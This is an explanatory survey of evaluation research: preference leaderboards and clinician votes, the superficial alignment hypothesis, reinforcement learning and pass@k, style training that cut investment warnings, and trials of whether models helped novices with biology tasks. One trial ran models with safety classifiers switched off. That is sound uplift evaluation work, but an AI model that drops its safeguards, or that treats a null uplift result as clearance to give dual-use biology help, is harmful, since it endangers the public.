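Arena argues that there is nothing wrong with rewarding style, because a chat assistant has to communicate well. Someone who needs the daily limit for paracetamol is more likely to find "eight tablets" in bold at the top of an answer than in the fourth paragraph. Arena is more concerned that an attractive answer can hide errors.

Research on teaching supports this view. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which Schneider and colleagues found that headings, highlighting and similar signals improved, on average, how much people remembered and how well they applied it. The participants were studying one text, not choosing between two, so the result shows that layout can help readers but not that it explains how people vote.

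Voters also seem to want formatting only where it is useful. In the French data, code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on programming tasks and 6.1% lower odds on writing tasks. Bold text was associated with lower odds on translation tasks, although that could be chance. The researchers sorted the tasks by keywords and had not validated the method, so these differences are tentative.

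A person choosing a chat assistant has good reason to look at the raw ranking. A ranking adjusted for layout is more useful to a developer whose software strips out all markup. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and stating what the adjustment removes.

### Preferred answers in medicine

The danger that Arena describes is greatest where errors can injure people. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied 26,804 votes by more than 736 clinicians on the answers of 13 models. The clinicians didn't know which model wrote each answer. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy, with a negative rating meaning a clinically significant failure.

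The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, received a negative harmlessness rating 18.0% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost as popular, but its rate was 7.2%. Llama 3.3 70B, the second least preferred of the 12 models in the published table, had the second-lowest rate, 6.8%. Calculated from the table, the correlation between preference score and failure rate across those 12 models is about −0.06, which is practically no relationship. The paper gives a correlation of −0.61 beside its chart of preference and failure, but the table's figures don't reproduce it.

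The models didn't all answer the same cases, and some had to interpret heart tracings, where failures were very common. Comparing models is therefore risky. It is safer to look at individual votes, where one clinician compared two answers to the same question and rated both. Elhassan and colleagues had 5,168 such comparisons, and their figures imply the following:

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Both rated the same | Chosen answer rated lower |
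|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

When clinicians rated one answer safer than the other, they chose it 93% of the time, and when they rated one more accurate, they chose it 97% of the time. These votes don't support the idea that clinicians often knowingly prefer a dangerous answer because it reads well. The percentages may be somewhat inflated, because a clinician who likes an answer may rate it more generously on everything.

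Elhassan and colleagues stress that in 39% to 46% of votes, depending on the criterion, the chosen answer was rated no higher than the other, and most of these cases were ties. Choosing the clearer answer was reasonable if both were safe, but if both were unsafe, the vote still produced a winner, and the Bradley-Terry model counted it like any other win. An unsafe model can therefore earn a high rating by being slightly better than other unsafe models, because the ratings are based only on comparisons, with no minimum standard.

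The study also compared how well different features predict the votes, using a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1. Accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.551, what the researchers call surface features scored 0.588, and all the features together scored 0.731. The surface features include length and the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness. Completeness is hardly a surface feature in medicine, where leaving out a warning can cause harm. Adding the surface features and the few signs of refusal or referral to the ratings for accuracy and harmlessness improves the fit by only 0.18, so most of what the surface features predict can already be predicted from those ratings.

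Clinicians preferred longer answers more often, but they also gave a negative harmlessness rating to 49.7% of long answers, compared with 22.6% of short ones. Difficult cases may explain part of this, since they can call for longer answers and also lead to more mistakes. To find out whether length itself misleads clinicians, a tester would have to shorten a random selection of answers without removing medical advice. Elhassan and colleagues recommend reporting failure rates alongside preference, which would reveal when clinicians prefer an unsafe model, even if nobody knew why they preferred it.

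## Does post-training add abilities or change how a model answers?

Arena voters and clinicians compare finished assistants, and the length, layout and tone of the answers come largely from post-training. Researchers disagree about what else post-training contributes. If it changes only how a model answers, a developer who wants a more knowledgeable or capable model has to improve pre-training. If it also adds abilities, tests of a base model can miss abilities that a little further training would add.

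### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that post-training teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for post-training, so they fine-tuned LIMA on only 1,000 examples. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers shared the style of a helpful assistant.

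Crowd workers compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. They rated its answers equal to or better than those of Google's Bard 58% of the time, and those of OpenAI's DaVinci003 65% of the time. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model trained from the same base on 52,000 examples. In separate tests on a smaller model, better and more varied examples raised the grades, while more examples of the same kind did not. But these were all judgements of overall quality, which style can influence, so they couldn't show whether LIMA's facts and reasoning were as good as its style.

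### Models that imitated ChatGPT

Later that year, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) compared such ratings with factual tests in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, many from conversations users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

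The imitation model closely matched ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%, almost as often as ChatGPT did on a second try (83%). The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the base model to 98% for the imitation model. In one case, the imitation model explained the difference between two learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary, much as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong.

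Scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell after this training:

| Training after pre-training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's answers on many subjects | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the imitation models had copied its style but not its accuracy, and that modest fine-tuning mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

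The table can't fully separate the two, because Natural Questions is scored by exact match, which favours a model trained to answer in a few words over one trained to answer in full sentences. Some of the 12-point difference between the two trained 7-billion-parameter models may therefore come from format. But the models trained on many subjects also failed to improve on MMLU, where the answer is only an option letter, so format is unlikely to explain everything.

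### What more examples teach

The hypothesis also implies that performance should stop improving after a few examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that it didn't. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that need several steps. Accuracy *P* rose with the number of examples *D* roughly as a power law:

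$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If *b* were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. A model judge sorted the wrong answers to mathematics and multi-step questions by type of error. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew.

Raghavendra and colleagues also trained two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter base model, one on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The LIMA version answered 14.7% of the GSM8K test correctly and the mathematics version 46.5%. Yet a model judge preferred the LIMA version's answer on 84.4% of the questions and the mathematics version's on 0.24%. The judge therefore preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% of the questions.

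It is less clear that the mathematics examples taught the model to reason. The examples break each problem into smaller questions, and a model that learns to write out such steps may be using an ability it already had. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this when they write that models may improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively".

They also wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after the base model's training data ended. The base model got 8% of the direct questions right. A version trained on multi-step questions, which contained no newer information, got 32%. The gain could come from better guessing or clearer answers, but not from new knowledge of the events.

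Training after pre-training can add facts, though more slowly than it changes style. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, trained models on up to a million biomedical abstracts. They had ChatGPT rewrite documents to change only the style, the topic or the facts, then compared the probabilities the models assigned to the original and rewritten versions. The models quickly learned to favor the academic style and biomedical topic, even when only a tiny fraction of their parameters could change. They learned facts more slowly, and limiting the trainable parameters hindered this learning. However, training a model to predict the text of a million abstracts is more like continued pre-training than like fine-tuning on LIMA's 1,000 examples.

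### Changing only the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, looked inside the network for the superficial part of post-training. A model's last layer converts its internal state into a score for each token. They took a LLaMA 2 base model, froze everything except this layer, and trained the layer to reproduce the chat version's outputs. They reasoned that the last layer can change which words the model chooses but not how the earlier layers process the text.

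| Model | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Toxicity score | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 0.77 | 34% |
| 7B with new last layer | 14.0% | 0 | 66% |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 0 | 68% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 0.85 | 23% |
| 13B with new last layer | 22.6% | 0 | 55% |
| 13B chat | 32.4% | 0 | 71% |

The new layer removed all the measured toxicity, and it did equally well on a test of harmful requests. In mathematics, it achieved 58% of the chat versions' improvement on average. Chen and colleagues conclude that much of post-training is superficial, but that reasoning needs deeper changes.

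One of their examples suggests that even the superficial part affects reasoning. A customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model adds the three prices, ignoring the quantities, and answers $203. With the new last layer, the model begins its reply with "To find the total cost" and multiplies each price by the quantity, correctly getting $204, $160 and $330, but then adds these up to $894 instead of $694.

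The frozen layers must have contributed to those multiplications, since the new opening gave them different text to process. The new layer therefore changed the answer's content as well as its style. The toxicity result shows what the model tends to write, but not whether it can still write toxic text.

### Measuring the missing information

These studies use different signs that post-training is superficial, such as a small number of examples or a change to only one layer. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a common measure. They define the complexity of a task *T* at a target score *δ* as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches it:

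$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems written in ordinary English is presumably very long, because it has to understand language as well as calculate. It can be much shorter if it is free to use a trained model. With *θ* for the model's parameters, the conditional complexity is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

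where *P*<sub>θ</sub> is a program with access to those parameters. The parameters don't count towards its length. The difference between the two complexities is the information that the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many complex tasks need only a short program once a pre-trained model is available. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't set a cut-off for "short", and instead plot the best score they found at each length.

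No general method can find the shortest program, but any program that works sets an upper bound on its length. If a 10,000-bit program scores 70%, the conditional complexity at 70% is at most 10,000 bits. The researchers built programs that contained a prompt, a small training set or a set of extra parameters. They used the model itself to compress the text, so text that the model already expects takes up very little space. A token with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 10 bits for a probability of 1 in 1,024.

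On GSM8K, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of about 545 bytes (4,358 bits) raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and longer programs gave no substantial further improvement. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use these results to answer Raghavendra and colleagues. Vergara-Browne's version of the hypothesis requires only that a short program reach a stated score, and the last few points may need far more information.

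Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. The pre-trained SmolLM3 3B needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score, 58.4%. That is roughly enough to store a complete new set of its parameters. The pre-trained Olmo 3 7B reached its best score, 67.6%, with a program of about 625 kilobytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference to either model's score. The researchers conclude that pre-training makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach.

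For SmolLM3, post-training also raised the best score to 82.8%, 24 points above anything the researchers had reached from the pre-trained version. Easier access alone can't readily explain this gain. One possible reason is that the developers of both models included the GSM8K training questions in post-training. The information needed for a high score may also have moved into the parameters, where this measure no longer counts it. The 6.2 gigabytes is only an upper bound, so a much shorter program might do just as well.

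### Does a short program change only style?

A 545-byte program that more than doubles a model's mathematics score shows that the model already contained most of what it needed. The program may still have changed how the model reasons, and not only its style. Similarly, a six-digit combination contains about 20 bits of information whatever is in the safe, so it can't be the source of the contents, but it gives access to them.

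A short program can also supply an ability or a fact. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor fits into a line or two of code, and a model that lacked the method would gain an ability by reading it. The name of the club where Oasis first played is knowledge, though it takes only a few dozen bits. Style can take a lot of information. Recording a publisher's 10,000 arbitrary choices between two spellings takes 10,000 bits, more than twice the length of the program that raised Olmo's score to 72.2%.

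The measure therefore supports the claim that most of the information comes from pre-training, but it doesn't show that the rest is only format. It also doesn't count the work of finding the program. Someone without the combination may need a million attempts to open the safe. Similarly, a tester who has tried several prompts without success hasn't shown that no short prompt would work.

### Does reinforcement learning teach new reasoning?

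Many developers train models to reason by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a group of answers to a problem with a known solution, and a program gives each answer a reward *r* of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common method then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. The tiny constant *ε* prevents division by zero. If two of eight answers are right, *A* is about 1.7 for each right answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If all eight are wrong, *A* is 0 for every answer and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of the method.

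It suggests that reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that the model already produces from time to time. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of solving a problem is

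$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one in 10% of its attempts and the other in 2%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first in 90% of its attempts and the second never. The average scores are:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

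With one attempt, the trained model looks far better. With 256, the base model can solve both problems and the trained model only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models led when *k* was small, but the models that reinforcement learning had started from, which in mathematics were base models, overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning made the models better at finding solutions within their reach but reduced the range of problems they could solve. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could expand that range.

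In these experiments, the base models could reach many of the solutions by reasoning, although lucky guesses could explain some of their success over many attempts. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the solutions to the GSM8K problems that a model rarely got right. The base model had answered 25 of these correctly, and for 24 it had written at least one solution with valid reasoning. Guessing is also much less likely to succeed in programming, where the code has to pass a set of tests.

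### Is one success in 128 an ability?

In Harding and Sharadin's sense, a model has a capability only if it succeeds reliably. A base model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts therefore lacks that capability when it gets only one attempt, and its rare successes are useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. If reinforcement learning raises the model's success rate from 1% to 90%, the model has gained a capability when given one attempt, even if every correct solution resembles one the base model could have written.

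The same improvement from training can also look like greater reliability on a short task and a new ability on a long one. Suppose a base model gets each step right 80% of the time, and training raises this to 98%. On a task of 20 independent steps, the chance of success rises from 1.2% to 67%, but the base model still has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. On a task of 100 independent steps, the trained model succeeds 13% of the time, while the base model succeeds about once in five billion attempts.

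Some of the improvement on a single attempt may also come from format. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, and the models often produced unformatted or nonsensical replies. Suppose a base model solves half the problems but states the answer in a readable format in only 60% of those cases. It will score 30%, and training that fixes only the format will raise its score to 50%. With many attempts, format hardly affects the score, because one readable correct answer per problem is enough. This may help explain why base models catch up.

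Some developers reward format directly. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) explains that DeepSeek-R1's training gave one reward for a correct result and another for following the required structure. The mathematics models that Yue and colleagues mainly tested were trained with rewards only for correct results, but this also favours readable answers, because an answer the grading program can't read gets no reward. Giving the base model a few worked examples before comparing it with the trained model would give a better estimate of how much reasoning had improved.

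Researchers in 2026 largely accept that standard training can narrow the range of problems a model solves, and are now trying to prevent it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. It proposes a method to preserve those solutions, but says the method doesn't discover new ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. It agrees that a model learns nothing from problems when all its attempts fail, but argues that some outside structure in training can make those problems informative.

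If that works, the limit comes from the usual training method, not from reinforcement learning itself. Yue and colleagues had also suggested that larger-scale training, or training a model through many turns of interaction with an environment, might produce new reasoning. Their mathematics experiments, which used models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, show that a higher score on one attempt isn't proof of new reasoning, but they don't establish what much longer training does to the largest commercial models.

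### Giving every model the same practice

Training a model on material similar to a test, such as other multiple-choice exams, can also make it look more able than another model. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". It differs from leaking the test questions, and they don't regard it as malpractice. The two versions of one base model in Raghavendra and colleagues' study differed by 32 points in mathematics only because one had been trained on similar problems.

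One remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same relevant examples before testing it. Suppose an older model scores 45% and a newer one 60%, but after this fine-tuning they score 62% and 63%. Most of the original 15-point gap then came from differences in how much the models had already trained on similar examples.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found something similar on MMLU. Newer models seemed to score higher than older ones with the same amount of pre-training computation, but after the adjustment, both groups followed the same relationship between computation and accuracy.

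The adjustment also changed the evidence for emergence, the apparently sudden appearance of an ability once models pass a certain size. Before the adjustment, small models scored near chance on MMLU and only large ones did well. After practice, accuracy began to rise at much smaller sizes, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that cases of emergence largely vanished. The smaller models may already have had some of the knowledge but been unable to use it on the test. Hu and Frank similarly found that extra task demands hide more of a weaker model's ability than of a stronger one's.

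A difference in scores that disappears after practice wasn't necessarily caused by format. Practice questions can also teach facts and methods or help a model recall what it has stored, and the adjustment doesn't separate these effects from learning the format. The adjusted scores are more useful to a developer comparing pre-training methods, while the original scores are more useful to someone who will use the models as they are, if the work resembles the test.

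### When style training changes more than style

Training meant only to change a model's style can also change what it tells people. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained Qwen3.8-27B on 519 examples of short, plain Korean replies. The share of replies with bullet points fell from 97.3% to 0.6%, and the typical length fell from about 1,480 characters to 152. Han then tested whether the model gives standard investment warnings and whether it declines to answer when it lacks evidence, neither of which the training had targeted.

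The warnings included the risk of losing the money invested. A strict detector found the relevant warnings in 27.6% of cases before the style training and 6.1% afterwards. To test whether reply length caused the drop, Han told both versions how long to make their replies. At 100 or 200 characters there was no clear difference, and at 400 or 800 the style-trained version was 3 to 5 points behind. Shorter replies are therefore enough to produce most of the drop, although this doesn't prove they caused all of it. Han also couldn't confirm from the records which version had produced each set of replies in the warnings tests, so these results need repeating.

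The other test used questions about social groups that can't be answered from the information given. The correct response is that the answer is unknown, but the original model named someone 18.6% of the time. In three training runs on the short replies, this rate rose by 1.3, 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points, and only the first increase was clearly more than chance. Han also trained three versions on the same prompts with the original long replies, and their rates fell by 1.4 to 1.6 points. On average, the rate was 2.3 points higher after training on short replies than after training on long ones, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 3.6.

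The control runs suggest that the form of the training answers affected the model's tendency to answer, since the prompts and training method were the same. But the short replies also contained fewer hedges and clarifying questions, and Han couldn't determine which feature mattered. When the text did contain the answer, the model's accuracy was 89.8%, compared with 88.2% before the training, so it hadn't become worse at the task.

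The style-trained model hadn't lost the ability to give warnings either. Han trained it on another 1,076 replies that included them, and the detector then found warnings in 94.5% of cases. The model's replies to ordinary prompts were still short, at about 200 characters.

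## Do knowledge tests predict success in practical tasks?

A high examination score is little evidence that people will benefit from what a model knows. Han's style-trained model, for example, could still give investment warnings, but an investor gains nothing from a warning that the model leaves out or that he reads and ignores. To help someone succeed at a practical task, a model has to know the relevant facts, apply them over as many steps as the task takes, and convey the result to the user, who then has to act on it. Suppose that a model knows what it needs 95% of the time, and that each of the other three stages succeeds 60% of the time when the earlier ones have. The user would then succeed about 21% of the time, and perfect knowledge would raise that to only about 22%.

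### Defining a concept and using it

Short examinations work for people because people misunderstand a concept in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and every example wrong, so an examiner can infer a lot from a few answers. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same inference works for models only if they misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognised that its own words didn't rhyme. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding".

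"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, the failure rate was 0.40 at writing an example, 0.40 at editing one and 0.55 at deciding whether an example fitted. The last figure is double the actual error rate, so that guessing would score 1. The models therefore misjudged a little over a quarter of the examples.

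The study did not measure a failure rate for people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but students also recite definitions they can't apply. The researchers accept that one definition may be too little evidence of understanding. When they also required a model to classify several examples correctly, its later answers improved only modestly. Some tasks also require more than understanding the concept. For example, to invent a game in which only certain players have a dominant strategy, a model must construct and check the game as well as know what "dominant" means.

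In another test, each model judged examples it had written itself. GPT-4o scored 0.64 for inconsistency and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04, where 1 means no better than chance. But DeepSeek-R1 failed at using concepts about as often as the other models did. Conflicting ideas of the same concept may therefore explain some of GPT-4o's errors, but they don't explain DeepSeek-R1's well. All the models are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

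### Carrying out a plan that the tester supplies

A model can also fail at a long task even when it has every fact it needs and knows what to do next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by putting the knowledge and the plan in the prompt. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the tester names a word, and the model looks up the word's number and adds it to a running total.

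If a model gets each step right with the same probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, its chance of a perfect run falls to *s* after about

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. With *s* at one half, a model that is right 99% of the time lasts 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time lasts 693. A short test would hardly distinguish them.

All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3 32B, the chance of a run with no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that would have taken more than 60 turns, so its accuracy must have fallen. Sinha and colleagues found one cause by altering the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals they inserted, the more errors the models made at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models with thinking enabled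 did not.

GPT-5 could add up as many as 2,176 words in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without writing out their steps, even very large models couldn't add up more than six.

Missing facts can't explain these failures, but the test is narrower than most work. A single mistake ends a perfect run, whereas an employee can notice and fix an error, or use a spreadsheet. Sinha and colleagues regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. It may not be necessary for a model that can use a program to do the arithmetic.

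### Predicting how AI scientists perform

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied more realistic work in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B as research agents, each with two harnesses, more than 25,000 times in total across eight scientific settings. Some settings had a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. In others, the agent had to form and test hypotheses, for example to work out the hidden layout of an electrical circuit.

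For each setting, the researchers also wrote one set of questions about the facts it required and another about the inferences. They estimated knowledge and reasoning separately from the answers, using item response theory, a method from educational testing:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates able models from less able ones. The study then used both abilities to predict how often the agents succeeded.

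Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the paper's statistical model explained, the setting and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the harness for 1.5%. Knowledge and all other factors accounted for at most about 27%. The paper's abstract attributes the 41.4% to "the base model" (here the language model without its harness), but that figure is for reasoning ability alone.

This is some evidence that questions about inferences predict practical success better than questions about facts. But with only three models, each question has just eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers. That is very little data for estimating the question's difficulty and sharpness as well as the models' abilities. A model that reasons better may also differ in other ways that help it succeed. Knowledge still mattered in two of the settings, where two of the three models practically lacked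 the knowledge they needed. The harness had a small effect, but the study used only two fairly simple harnesses, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a harness can matter far more.

The question scores were less informative about how the agents worked. In 68% of the records that Ríos-García and colleagues analysed, an agent gathered evidence but did not use it, and in 71% it never revised a belief. Stronger models recalled more relevant facts and carried out procedures more accurately, but their reasoning had much the same structure as that of weaker models. Some of this may be harmless, since an agent whose first belief was right has nothing to revise, and agents ignored evidence most often (82%) in the settings with a known procedure, where they also did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under test, labelled the records, although its labels agreed closely with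 human experts' labels on a sample of 25.

The researchers then gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps helped with a known procedure. But on tasks that required hypotheses or strategic planning, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run, which may have contained most of the answer.

### From the model to the patient

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a trial in which the models had the relevant medical knowledge but the people using them mostly didn't benefit. *Nature Medicine* published the study in February 2026, but the data come from autumn 2024. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions they suspected and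 choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right action when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
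| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using these models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right action and worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. The models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they had the full scenario, partly because users left out details. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, at most about half the users could have included it in their final answer. The models suggested an average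 of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, while 38.7% of the conditions that users listed were correct. Users were therefore only slightly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

The models also made errors. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice from a model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The comparison with the models alone may also exaggerate the loss, because a model that lists many conditions has more chances to include a relevant one than a person who lists one or two.

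A model's high score on examination questions didn't mean that its users would do well. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing examinations, that covered the same conditions as their scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results on a scenario had no relationship to how often real people identified its conditions.

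Newer models would probably do better alone, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better or whether the gap between models alone and people using them would only grow. Models might narrow this gap by asking users about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, even without more medical knowledge.

### Novices in a laboratory

The usefulness of advice on laboratory work also depends on whether the user can carry it out. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested only tasks that people can do on a computer. Novices with access to models from mid-2025 were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is probably a ratio of odds, since the largest increase on any one set of tasks was about fourfold. The models alone often did better than the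 novices using them, much as in the medical trial.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examines the question in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled a sensitive procedure. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had leading models with their safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

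There were so few successes that the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models cutting success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The partial results look better for the models. In a later, unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, access to models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by an estimated 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with models were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The models therefore seem to have helped novices start and get further, without clearly helping them finish.

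*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks and traced the gap between the two studies partly to choices made before any manual work. Participants first had to choose the right materials and method, a problem they could solve entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones, often after wrong advice from a model. Only 29 had a correct combination of materials and method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded.

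That raises the success rate at the manual stage from 21% to 41%. The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, much of what looked like a lack of manual skill was a failure of the model's knowledge or reasoning.

### What the null result says about newer models

The trial found no significant benefit, but its low power makes this weak evidence of no benefit, even for the models it used. Suppose we had thought before the trial that the models were equally likely to double the odds of success or to have no effect. The trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, so its null result would lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. With the 90% power the researchers had wanted, a null result would have lowered it to about 10%.

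Hong and colleagues' results are even weaker evidence about models from late 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that mid-2025 models performed much worse than 2026 models on poorly written prompts. A later trial could therefore find a larger benefit. But we can't infer from correct advice on one step how many novices would finish, since they would still have to follow the advice and do the manual work. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

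People with more practice than the participants might get more from the same models. Participants had four hours of training in using models, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which someone working alone would have to obtain.

### Ruling a risk out and ruling it in

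Developers use knowledge tests to decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, beyond which it needs stronger safeguards. A low score can be stronger evidence for safety than a high one is for danger. If a harmful project depends on facts that a model can supply only 10% of the time, and the user can't get them elsewhere, the project will succeed at most 10% of the time. If the model can supply them 95% of the time, the chance of success could be anywhere from 0 to 95%, depending on how well everything else goes.

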